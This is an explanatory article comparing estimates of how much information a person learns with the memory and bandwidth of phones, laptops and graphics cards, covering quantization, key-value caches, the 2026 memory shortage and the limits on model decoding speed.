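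Byrnes checked the 10-gigabyte figure by noting that a person would accumulate that much by permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years. The arithmetic is right, since 25 years is 790 million seconds, which gives 79 billion bits, or 9.9 gigabytes. But the calculation includes hours of sleep, and 100 bits per second is 50 times Landauer's rate and twice the fastest rate that Zheng and Meister list. Byrnes thought it might be too high. The check suggests that 10 gigabytes is generous, but it doesn't confirm the method used to reach that figure.

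### Kim Peek and the correction to 100 gigabytes

In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized 9,000 or even 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this text alone might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more, depending on how Peek stored it. He now considered a limit of 10 gigabytes "pretty shaky" and was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes.

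He kept his forecast that a gaming PC would probably be enough for AGI because, he said, it already allowed for errors of this size. The difference still affects which hardware would be enough. Ten gigabytes would just fit in a high-end phone's working memory, while 100 gigabytes would need something like the 128-gigabyte RTX Spark. The graphics card Byrnes had in mind has only 24 gigabytes.

The evidence for Peek's feats is mixed. A profile in Scientific American reports that he read Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* in 85 minutes. Four months later, he could name the Russian radio operator, give the page that described him and quote several passages. This was an informal check on parts of one book. Deseret News' *The world’s smartest man lived in the Salt Lake City library* describes Peek answering questions about ZIP codes and calendar dates in front of large audiences, so there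 is little doubt that his memory was exceptional. But the article calls the 12,000 books an estimate, and *Kim Peek*, an encyclopedia entry, traces that number to a newspaper article. To establish the total, someone would have had to test him on random pages from a random sample of the books.

The reported speed is also a reason for doubt. Peek reportedly read a page in 8 to 10 seconds. A page of 300 words has about 1,700 characters, so memorizing it word for word at that speed would require storing roughly 200 bits per second, more than ten times the card champion's rate. Zheng and Meister argue that anyone with a truly photographic memory would win every memory contest, yet the champions stay near 10 bits per second. They know of one scientific report consistent with photographic memory, a 1970 study of a person who seemed to combine two patterns of 10,000 dots seen on different days. That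 would have required about 100 bits per second, but they found no later study that supported it.

They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight, a feat that looks astonishing but may involve little information. Even if the artist placed 1,000 buildings correctly after 45 minutes in the air, with 1,000 possible styles for each, that would be only 10,000 bits, or about 4 per second of flight.

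The same is true of Peek's books. If a book has 500,000 characters and each carries one bit, 12,000 books contain 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Even if every claim about Peek is true, the text doesn't require 10 gigabytes, let alone 100. He would have needed much more only if he had stored the pages as pictures, and nothing in these accounts shows that he did. Byrnes's higher figure is best understood as a safety margin.

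### Skills, senses and inheritance

Recall and recognition tests provide little information about skills. In a New York Times (2024) report on Zheng and Meister's work, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he accepted the low rate for conscious tasks and memories.

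A skill that involves a high rate of signals doesn't necessarily take much storage, because a short program can send a robot's joints thousands of commands a second. AI models can recognize speech, produce it, identify objects in images or control a robot at least decently, and Byrnes believes that each could be compressed to less than a gigabyte. He asks what would fill the hundreds of gigabytes in a larger estimate. Decent performance is a lower standard than human skill, so human skill could take more storage, but a dozen such models would still add only about 12 gigabytes.

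The senses are a more serious problem for the low estimates, because they supply far more data than people can report. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The nerve from the eye to the brain has a million fibers, and if each sends 50 impulses per second at 2 bits per impulse, the nerve can carry 100 million bits per second. At that rate, one nerve would fill 59 terabytes in less than two months, so the brain must discard nearly everything. Even if it kept only one bit in 100,000, it would store 1,000 bits per second and reach 100 gigabytes in 25 years.

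Zheng and Meister doubt that people learn much information this way. In experiments they discuss, raising kittens surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines with orientations in a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general properties of images also take few bits to describe, since they are much the same in every part of the view.

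This argument covers only what scenes have in common. People also learn to recognize particular faces, voices and places without trying to memorize them, and nobody knows how much information that takes. For example, if a person learned 100,000 of them at 10,000 bits each, the total would be 125 megabytes. To reach 100 gigabytes, each would have to take 8 million bits, about as much as the text of 16 books.

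People also inherit information through their genome, which has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds, so it stores 2 bits, and the whole genome stores 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. This is a very generous upper limit on the inherited part of a brain's design, because most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. A machine might need some equivalent of that design in its program, but adding the whole genome to any of the larger estimates would change them little. The genome is also far too small to specify 100 trillion synapses one by one, since it has only one bit for every 16,000 or so synapses.

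The table compares these estimates with the brain's capacity of 59 terabytes. Even at one bit per synapse, the capacity would be 125 times the largest estimate.

| Estimate | Size | Capacity is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Native language only (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.6 MB | 37 million |
| Long-term memory, from tests (Landauer) | 125 MB | 470,000 |
| Genome, inherited and not learned | 0.8 GB | 74,000 |
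| 100 years at 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 4 GB | 15,000 |
| Comparison with GPT-3 (Byrnes, 2023) | 10 GB | 5,900 |
| 100 years at 50 bits per second, the fastest rate listed | 20 GB | 3,000 |
| Corrected upper limit (Byrnes, 2024) | 100 GB | 590 |

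## How large a model fits in a phone or laptop

A model can't use all of a phone's memory, because the operating system and other apps need some of it. How much is left depends on the phone and on which other apps are running.

### Working memory in late 2026

Apple does not advertise the memory of its phones, but MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) gives figures from Apple's software for developers. Both phones have 12 gigabytes, the same as the previous year's Pro models, but cost $100 more. The ordinary iPhone 17 has 8 gigabytes, too little for Apple's most powerful on-device model. That model, which provides more expressive Siri voices and more accurate dictation, needs 12 gigabytes, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026).

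Samsung (2026) lists 12 gigabytes of memory for most versions of its Galaxy S26 phones and 16 for the Ultra with the most storage. Some gaming phones have had more. iFixit lists the Redmagic 11 Pro with up to 24 gigabytes, but the most Notebookcheck reports for its successor is 16.

Most people's phones have less memory. The market research firm TrendForce wrote in May that 12 gigabytes was becoming the norm for high-end phones, 8 for mid-range phones and about 4 for the cheapest. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) projects an average of 8.5 gigabytes for the year.

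An ordinary laptop has about 16 gigabytes of memory. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, mentions holiday deals on such laptops for under $500. Machines at the top of the consumer market, like the RTX Spark, have 128 gigabytes. Apple has sold laptops with that much since 2023, and in March 2025 it launched a Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 gigabytes, for about $9,500.

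### What the system and other apps leave

The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* reports that a phone often has less than 4 gigabytes of memory available after the operating system's share. A model can use more than that, but it then has to compete with other apps for memory.

In *mzCache*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this competition on a Samsung Galaxy S25+ with 12 gigabytes of memory. They ran a small language model with a long text in its key-value cache, and over about 45 minutes they switched between it and popular apps such as Instagram, YouTube, Roblox and the camera. When memory runs short, Android first removes data that idle apps are not using, and if that does not free enough, it shuts some of those apps down. Android's ordinary memory management shut down the language model in all ten rounds. Each time, the phone had to reload the parameters and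 reprocess the whole text before the model could answer.

Yu and colleagues wrote software that releases part of the model's memory whenever Android requests memory, and restores it when the user returns. When the software released about 25% of the model's memory at each request, the model kept running through all ten rounds. When it released 15%, Android shut the model down in four of the ten. Even without a shutdown, restoring a model from flash is slow. In one example, the wait for the first word rose from 0.8 to 16 seconds.

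Google avoids the wait on its own phones by locking the parameters of its Gemini Nano model in memory, so Android cannot remove them. Other apps then cannot use that memory, even when nobody is using the model. In a test that Yu and colleagues cite, the Pixel 9 Pro left only 13 of its 16 gigabytes for apps.

### Parameters plus cache

A running model needs memory for its parameters and its key-value cache:

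memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter) / 8 + key-value cache

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 600 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.2 gigabytes.

For every token in the text, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers. One, the key, helps later tokens determine how relevant this token is to them, and the other, the value, contains the information they take from it. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, and each key or value consists of 8 groups of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

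2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes

A text of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, therefore needs 0.94 gigabytes of memory. A text of 32,768 tokens needs 3.8 gigabytes, about three times as much as the model's parameters. Yu and colleagues give 0.9 and 3.5 gigabytes for the same model because they count a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes instead of a billion. A phone assistant that uses its owner's messages and emails could accumulate text of these lengths in a day.

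Cache size depends more on a model's design than on its parameter count. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has more parameters than Qwen3-0.6B but needs less than a third as much cache per token.

Ordinary file compression hardly shrinks the cache. The methods built into Android reduced the caches of five small models by 0.2% to 9.3%, because they rely on repeated strings of bytes and a cache contains few. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the cache, and this had little effect on accuracy in tests on 428 questions about long documents.

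### Rounding with shared scale factors

Quantization does the same for parameters. The simplest method splits them into small groups, often of 32, and gives each group a scale factor. To store each parameter in 4 bits, the software finds the one furthest from zero in the group and divides its absolute value by 7 to get the scale. It then divides every parameter by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits in 4 bits. When the model runs, the processor multiplies each whole number by the scale to recover the parameter's approximate value.

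The table shows what happens to four parameters that share a scale.

| Bits | Possible values | 0.12 becomes | −0.70 becomes | 0.33 becomes | 0.04 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.121 | −0.700 | 0.331 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.100 | −0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.233 | −0.700 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.700 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a bit roughly doubles the gap between neighboring values. At 8 bits, the rounding errors are tiny. At 3 bits, 0.12 and 0.33 round to the same number, and at 2 bits only the largest parameter is still nonzero.

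The largest parameter sets the scale, so it causes most of the error in the others. If −0.70 were in a different group, the scale for the remaining three would be less than half as large and they would keep more detail. Smaller groups therefore reduce the error, but they need more scale factors. A 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit to each, so "4-bit" storage takes 4.5 bits per parameter.

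Better methods reduce the error without using more bits. One spaces the possible values unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most parameters are. The common MXFP4 format does this with 4-bit values and one 8-bit scale per 32 parameters, an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version of a very large model, fits the spacing to each group, which allows groups of 512 parameters. Another method, GPTQ, rounds a layer's parameters a few at a time and adjusts those not yet rounded so that the errors partly cancel in the layer's output.

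### What a model loses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

In 2023 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter Llama model predicted text when its parameters were stored in fewer bits. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity was 5.91 at both 16 and 8 bits. It rose by 2% in a 4-bit format, 4% in a 3-bit format and 15% in a 2-bit format. The 2-bit format kept the most sensitive parameters at higher precision and averaged more than 3 bits per parameter, so a true 2-bit version would have been worse.

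Current models probably lose more. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models for *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) and then rounded their parameters. The increase in prediction error roughly followed

added error ≈ C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of tokens the model was trained on, N the number of parameters, P the bits per parameter, and the other letters constants fitted to the results. The damage grows with the amount of training and shrinks with the size of the model. A likely reason is that a heavily trained model makes use of the exact value of each parameter, while a lightly trained one has precision to spare. With enough training, Kumar and colleagues found, further training made the rounded model worse even though it improved the original.

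This matters most for small models, because developers train them on a lot of text to make up for their size. The Llama model in the 2023 measurements was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B, released a year later, was trained on almost 1,900. Kumar and colleagues' largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so their formula may not predict the exact loss in larger models.

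A developer can avoid much of the loss by rounding during training. In quantization-aware training, the model computes its output with rounded parameters, while the training program keeps precise copies and makes small adjustments to those. Training gradually finds parameters that still work after rounding. According to the review by Edge AI and Vision Alliance, a project called ParetoQ found that models trained at 2 bits or less learn fundamentally different representations, rather than coarser copies of the original's. Rounding a finished model to 2 bits is therefore a poor way to judge what a model trained at 2 bits can do.

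The lowest precision in serious use is about 1.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter is −1, 0 or 1, and choosing among three values takes log2(3), or 1.58, bits. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), Microsoft researchers trained such models from scratch, and at 3 billion parameters they predicted text as well as a 16-bit model of the same size while using 3.5 times less memory. But the researchers trained both on only 100 billion tokens, so the 16-bit model may not have needed all its precision. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) is better evidence because it has 2 billion parameters and learned from 4 trillion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter. It averaged 54 on a set of standard tests, compared with 55 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best 16-bit model of similar size in the comparison. Excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, BitNet's parameters took up 0.4 gigabytes and Qwen's took up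 2.6.

A fixed amount of memory can hold more parameters or more precise ones. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran 35,000 experiments for *The case for 4-bit precision* (2023) and found that 4 bits was nearly always best for models rounded after training. A 4-bit model beat an 8-bit model with half as many parameters, but going down to 3 bits to fit still more parameters did not improve results further. BitNet suggests that the best precision is lower for models trained at low precision from the start, but nobody has shown this for a model close to the size of the largest ones.

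### The largest model each device can hold

The next table assumes that parameters can take up 40% of the memory in a phone or ordinary laptop, leaving the rest for the cache, the system and other apps. For a 12-gigabyte phone, that is 4.8 gigabytes, which is optimistic if the phone often has less than 4 gigabytes free. Larger machines and graphics cards can devote more of their memory to a model, so the table assumes 75% for them. Storing scale factors would reduce the number of parameters that fit by about a tenth at 4 bits per parameter and by up to a fifth at 2 bits.

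| Device | Memory | Space for parameters | Largest model at 4 bits | Largest model at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest phones | 4 GB | 1.6 GB | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Mid-range phone, iPhone 17 | 8 GB | 3.2 GB | 6 billion | 13 billion |
| iPhone 18 Pro, most Galaxy S26 models | 12 GB | 4.8 GB | 10 billion | 19 billion |
| Top Galaxy S26 Ultra, ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 6.4 GB | 13 billion | 26 billion |
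| Graphics card in a gaming PC | 24 GB | 18 GB | 36 billion | 72 billion |
| RTX Spark | 128 GB | 96 GB | 192 billion | 384 billion |
| Largest Mac Studio of 2025 | 512 GB | 384 GB | 768 billion | 1.5 trillion |

By this calculation, Byrnes's first estimate of what a person has learned, 10 gigabytes, would fit on the graphics card but not in any of these phones or an ordinary laptop. His corrected estimate of 100 gigabytes would be slightly too large for an RTX Spark.

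The largest open-weight models are far bigger. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 290 times as many as the largest 4-bit model the table lists for an iPhone 18 Pro. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company released the parameters for public download on July 27, 2026. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, the model generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

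At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the entire working memory of 117 high-end phones, or the space for parameters in 15 RTX Sparks. There is little to gain from rounding because Moonshot AI already trained the model to work at 4 bits, starting after its initial training, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. The 2.5-bit version would still need about 875 gigabytes, more than twice the space in the largest Mac Studio.

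Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. At 4 bits each, these take up 52 gigabytes, which an RTX Spark could hold. But the model selects 16 of its 896 experts again in each layer for every token, so the other parameters must also be stored where the processor can read them quickly.

Large as it is, Kimi K3 takes up only about a fortieth of the brain's estimated 59 terabytes.

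### Why phones have so little memory

Phone makers could fit more memory, as the 24-gigabyte gaming phone shows, but most do not, mainly because of cost. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026) estimates that memory, including flash, made up more than 10% of the cost of parts in an iPhone 17 Pro Max, up from 8% in the equivalent phone of 2020. In phones with 16 to 24 gigabytes of working memory and a large amount of flash, the share can be more than 20%. Buyers pay for this memory even if they never run a large model on the phone.

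Limited space also restricts how much memory a phone can hold. Most phones stack the working memory on top of the processor, which keeps the connections short and saves room for the battery. But the stack can hold only a limited number of chips, and the memory sits on one of the hottest parts of the phone. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Innovation Crucial to Success of Agentic AI Era* (2025) suggests that makers may move the memory into a separate package for demanding AI, although that would take up space on the circuit board.

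More memory also uses more power when the phone is idle. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every charge many times a second, even when the screen is off. This is less of a problem for a laptop, which has a larger battery, and it hardly matters for a desktop.

In that June 2025 article, Counterpoint Research expected phones to need 32 gigabytes or more to run AI agents that carry out tasks across several apps. It drew on the views of Micron, which sells memory and would profit if phones had more. Since then, high-end phones have settled at 12 gigabytes, and TrendForce reports that manufacturers are making fewer with 16.

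### The memory shortage of 2026

Phones now compete with data centers for memory. A few companies make most of the world's DRAM, and they profit more from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside AI processors in data centers. IDC (2025), another market research firm, attributed the shortage partly to memory makers moving production from consumer memory to the kinds that data centers buy. High-bandwidth memory also takes up more factory capacity. Its chips are 35 to 45% larger than comparable DRAM chips, according to Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026*, so each silicon wafer yields about 30% fewer of them.

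TrendForce estimates that the price of the memory in high-end phones rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026. Its *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* puts the next quarter's rise at 8 to 13%, on top of that increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. That implies average prices were about 4.5 times as high, although part of the increase may come from a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory.

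Phone makers have responded by raising prices and dropping cheap models. In its December forecast, which Gangwar summarizes, IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, after a price increase of 28.7% in 2026 and a smaller one of 16.5% the next year. It expects phone sales to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and sales of phones under $200 to fall by two thirds. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) found that sales of phones under $100 had already dropped by almost 60% in the second quarter. The phones that disappear are mostly those with the least memory, so the average memory of a new phone can still rise by 10% in 2026 even though a buyer at a given price gets no more than before, and sometimes less.

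The shortage also gives companies a reason to run AI in the cloud instead of on personal devices. TrendForce reports that phone brands are working with app developers to reduce memory use and are expanding cloud-based services. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, partly because new factories are likely to supply AI servers first. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

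### The long-run price of memory

The fall in memory prices had already slowed considerably before the shortage. AI Impacts found in *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* that the price fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020, but that at the rate seen after 2010, the same drop would take about 14 years. At that rate, a 4.5-fold price increase offsets about nine years of price declines, though some of the increase should reverse when the shortage ends.

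iPhone memory has followed a similar course. The first iPhone, in 2007, had 128 megabytes, and the iPhone 5, in 2012, had a gigabyte, so the amount doubled about every 20 months. It then took 13 years to reach 12 gigabytes, doubling about every three and a half years.

If memory prices return to their pre-shortage level and then fall tenfold every 14 years, after about 18 years a phone with 250 gigabytes of memory would cost as much as a 12-gigabyte phone did before the shortage. It could hold a 100-gigabyte model in 40% of its memory. A phone with 59 terabytes, matching the brain's synapses, would reach that price after about 52 years. If prices fell as fast as they did in the twentieth century, these times would be about 7 and 18 years.

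## How memory bandwidth sets the speed of a model

A model that fits in a device's memory can still write slowly if the device's bandwidth is low.

### One step of decoding

To produce a token, the processor works through the model's layers in order. In each layer, it multiplies numbers that represent the latest token by the layer's parameters and adds up the products, so it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. The processor needs the same parameters for the next token, but by then it has overwritten them, because its own fast memory holds only tens of megabytes and the model takes up several gigabytes. It also cannot work on two tokens in one pass, because each token depends on the one before.

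The processor also reads the key-value cache for all the text so far. A token therefore takes at least as long as reading the active parameters and the cache once, which gives a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = bandwidth / (bytes of active parameters + bytes of cache)

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. If a phone reads 80 gigabytes per second and the text is short enough to ignore the cache, the model can generate at most 80 / 4 = 20 tokens per second.

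Longer texts lower the maximum speed. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each token of text adds 131,072 bytes to the cache. After 8,192 tokens, the phone has to read 5.1 gigabytes for every new token, which limits it to 16 tokens per second. After 32,768 tokens, the limit is below 10 tokens per second.

### Bandwidth in current phones and laptops

Bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory multiplied by the number of transfers per second. A connection 64 bits wide moves 8 bytes at a time, so 9.6 billion transfers per second give 76.8 gigabytes per second. That is the bandwidth of the A19 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 17 Pro, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). Apple (2026) announced a 50% increase for the chip's successor, to about 115 gigabytes per second. Notebookcheck points out that this matches leaks about a 96-bit connection, which would move 12 bytes at a time.

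Android phones have memory bandwidth close to the older iPhone's. The memory in phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 runs at 5.3 gigahertz, according to tbreak's *Qualcomm’s Experts Break Down Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*. With two transfers per cycle, each 64 bits wide, it moves about 85 gigabytes per second.

Laptops have wider connections to memory. Apple's M6 reads up to 170 gigabytes per second, and Apple (2026) lists 614 for the M5 Max. MacRumors' *Which Macs Will Get an M6 Chip and Which Won't?* (2026) reports that there will be no M6 Max, so the M5 Max will remain Apple's fastest laptop chip for now.

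The table gives the ceiling for Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits on each device, in tokens per second.

| Device | Bandwidth | Short text | After 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical high-end phone | 80 GB/s | 20 | 10 |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 115 GB/s | 29 | 14 |
| Laptop with M6 | 170 GB/s | 43 | 20 |
| RTX Spark | 300 GB/s | 75 | 36 |
| Laptop with M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 154 | 74 |

If each device runs the largest model it can hold, a phone can read through its model more times per second than a laptop with a lot of memory. A 12-gigabyte phone has room for about 4.8 gigabytes of parameters and can read them all 17 times a second, or 24 times on an iPhone 18 Pro. An RTX Spark has room for 96 gigabytes but can read them all only three times a second. A phone therefore runs out of space before a model becomes too slow to use, while a laptop with a lot of memory can hold models that it runs very slowly.

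The same arithmetic applies to estimates of how much a brain stores. If a phone could hold 59 terabytes, reading all of it once would take more than 12 minutes, so a model that used every parameter for each token would write about five tokens an hour. At Byrnes's 10 gigabytes of learned information, the limit would be 8 tokens per second, and at 100 gigabytes it would be slightly less than one.

### Idle arithmetic

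Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, set the time a processor spends reading parameters against the time it spends calculating with them. For a model with n parameters of b bytes each,

reading time = n × b / bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × n / operations per second

The longer of the two times sets the speed. Decoding takes 2n operations and reads n × b bytes, so it needs 2/b operations for each byte read. That is one operation per byte at 16 bits per parameter, and four at 4 bits.

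A phone chip that performs 40 trillion operations per second and reads 80 gigabytes per second can do 500 operations for each byte it reads. Decoding with 4-bit weights uses only four of them, or 0.8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the calculations for one token would take 0.4 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 50 milliseconds.

Real chips have similar proportions. According to MacRumors, the A19 Pro's AI circuits can perform about 35 trillion operations per second, or about 460 for each byte the memory can deliver. Apple doubled the AI processing power in the next chip but raised bandwidth by only half, so the ratio rose to about 600.

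These are advertised peaks for circuits that only do AI arithmetic, and programs rarely reach them. Bi and colleagues measured much lower ratios on five other devices, from 9 operations per byte on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, to 38 on an RTX 3090 graphics card. At those ratios, decoding at 4 bits would use between a tenth and almost half of the arithmetic capacity. The "99%" figure is specific to phones with large AI circuits, but bandwidth was also the tighter limit on all five devices.

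### Why prompts and crowds are cheaper

During prefill, the processor applies each parameter to the whole prompt at once. At 4 bits per parameter, a 125-token prompt requires 500 operations per byte of parameters, which is enough to keep the phone chip's arithmetic units fully busy. For longer prompts, the chip's arithmetic speed limits the speed of prefill.

The difference is large in practice. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference in the Shadows*, ran Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits on a OnePlus 13, a high-end Android phone. The phone processed a 512-token prompt in about one second, or around 520 tokens per second, and then took more than ten seconds to write 128 tokens, or around 12.5 per second.

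Data centers get the same advantage when generating text. A server that answers 100 people at once reads the parameters once to produce a token for each of them, although it still has to read 100 separate caches. A robot or a phone usually serves one user, so it cannot share each read among many, as Chen points out in *The Physical AI Inference Gap*. Data-center processors also read memory faster, at 2 to 3 terabytes per second, which is 30 to 50 times the rate of a phone, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance.

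A phone's owner can create a small batch by having the model write several answers to the same question at once. Eight answers would take little more time than one if their caches stayed small, and the user or a program could then pick the best.

### Measurements

Apple's change from the M4 chip to the M5 was close to a controlled test of the formula. The speed of AI arithmetic roughly quadrupled, while bandwidth rose by only 28%, as Çıtak (2025) reports in *Apple claims M5 runs AI models nearly 30% faster than M4*. When Apple ran six language model configurations on both chips, the first token appeared 3.3 to 4.1 times sooner on the M5, but the following tokens came only 1.19 to 1.27 times as fast. Apple had an interest in reporting a good result, but little reason to show that most of the added arithmetic speed did nothing for writing speed.

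In a wider test, speed did not rise in proportion to bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports timings for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA processors, with texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and 16 bits per parameter. With one model and a short text, the slowest processor, the L4, which reads 300 gigabytes per second, reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100, a data-center chip with 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27%, so it was only about four times as fast as the L4. Chen calls the usual account of decoding "true but incomplete".

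Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead. Each token requires many small calculations, and the computer's main processor has to start each one separately, which takes about the same time however fast the memory is. To test this, Chen had the software record the whole sequence once and replay it as a unit. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%, which fits the explanation. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its ceiling, so launch overhead of this kind can't be the main reason for the gap.

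The ceiling was also too high for long texts. Running Mistral 7B, the L4 reached 74% of its ceiling at 2,048 tokens but only 35% at 16,384, even though the formula already includes the larger cache. Reading the cache evidently took longer than its size alone would suggest.

Storing parameters in fewer bits did not always bring the expected speedup either. Going from 16 bits to 4 should have made the L4 almost four times as fast. One widely used program cut the time per token only from 62 milliseconds to 59, while a second cut it to 45 and a third to 17. The first program converts the parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying, which takes up much of the time saved. A buyer who compares devices by bandwidth alone could easily miss a threefold difference in speed due to software.

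Phones have less bandwidth than an L4, so launch overhead should matter less on them. The OnePlus 13 generated 12.5 tokens per second, about 60% of the formula's limit of 20 at 80 gigabytes per second, while other apps were running. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets*, found a similar pattern on phones and tablets from 2020 to 2023. The best devices differed little in decoding speed, while dedicated AI circuits processed prompts about ten times as fast as the same chip's main processor.

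Bi and colleagues also found that going to 4 bits helped most with short prompts and long answers, where the device spends nearly all its time decoding, and much less with long prompts and short answers. They conclude that a long prompt makes decoding use the processor's arithmetic capacity more efficiently. This is doubtful because, as they note elsewhere, a longer text means a larger cache to read. They timed each run from end to end, so the result may partly reflect the efficient prefill phase.

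### Other apps need the same memory

A phone's main processor, graphics processor and AI circuits all share one connection to memory. Xin and colleagues ran a language model in the background while a script swiped through 25 popular apps, one at a time. The share of frames that stuttered rose by 153% overall, and in Discord it was nearly 18 times as high as normal. The language model's decoding slowed by only 1.6%.

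In standard performance tests, the phone lost 37% to 50% of its speed, making it about as fast as phones two or three years older. Its main processor spent 3.8 times as many cycles waiting for data. The researchers ruled out the other likely causes. The processors were not overloaded or slowed by heat, and the language model was not crowding other apps out of the chip's fast memory.

The cause was a priority rule. Chip designers let the AI circuits go first because those circuits process camera video, where a delay means a lost frame. A language model running on the same circuits gets the same priority, even when it is only summarizing a notification.

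When a language model runs on the main processor instead, other programs can slow it down. Xiao and colleagues ran one this way on a Xiaomi 14 Pro while another AI program identified objects through the camera. With the language model using all eight processor cores, prefill slowed by almost 60% and decoding by more than 90%. They attribute this to competition for memory, but the two programs were also competing for the same cores, and the phone was hot enough to slow itself down, so the test can't separate these causes.

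A phone can't decode near its maximum speed and keep its screen smooth without extra work. Xin and colleagues wrote a program, Sereno, that detects signs of congestion and pauses the language model for a few milliseconds at a time. It reduced stuttering by 58.5% on average, to 6.2% of frames, compared with 4.9% when no model was running.

### Reading less for each token

A mixture of experts can raise the ceiling. A phone running one with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits could in principle write 53 tokens per second. Android Authority reports that Qualcomm designed the AI circuits in its newest phone chip for such models, with up to 30 billion parameters in total. But at 4 bits, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, more than the entire memory of an iPhone 18 Pro. Because the design saves bandwidth but needs more memory, it suits an RTX Spark much better than a phone. Qwen3-Next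 fits easily on an RTX Spark and could write at most 200 tokens per second there.

Model designers can also shrink the cache. Bi and colleagues compared three kinds of attention layer in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The layer that stores keys and values in compressed form was the fastest at every combination of prompt and answer length they tested.

Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the large model's weights are read from memory, without changing the model. A small draft model first generates several tokens, quickly because it has few parameters. The large model then processes them all in one pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own token for each position. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with its own, and discards the rest. The draft model then continues from there. Every pass yields at least one token,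 and the text is as good as the large model would produce alone.

The gain depends on how often the draft is right. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft model writes k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters drafts five tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, both at 4 bits. The phone reads half a gigabyte five times and 4 gigabytes once, and reading these 6.5 gigabytes takes 81 milliseconds. With a = 0.7, each pass yields 2.9 tokens on average, or 36 per second, compared with 20 without the draft model. With a = 0.4, each pass yields only 1.7 tokens, and the speed stays at about 20 per second. A poor draft model therefore doesn't help, and drafting speeds up predictable text more than surprising text.

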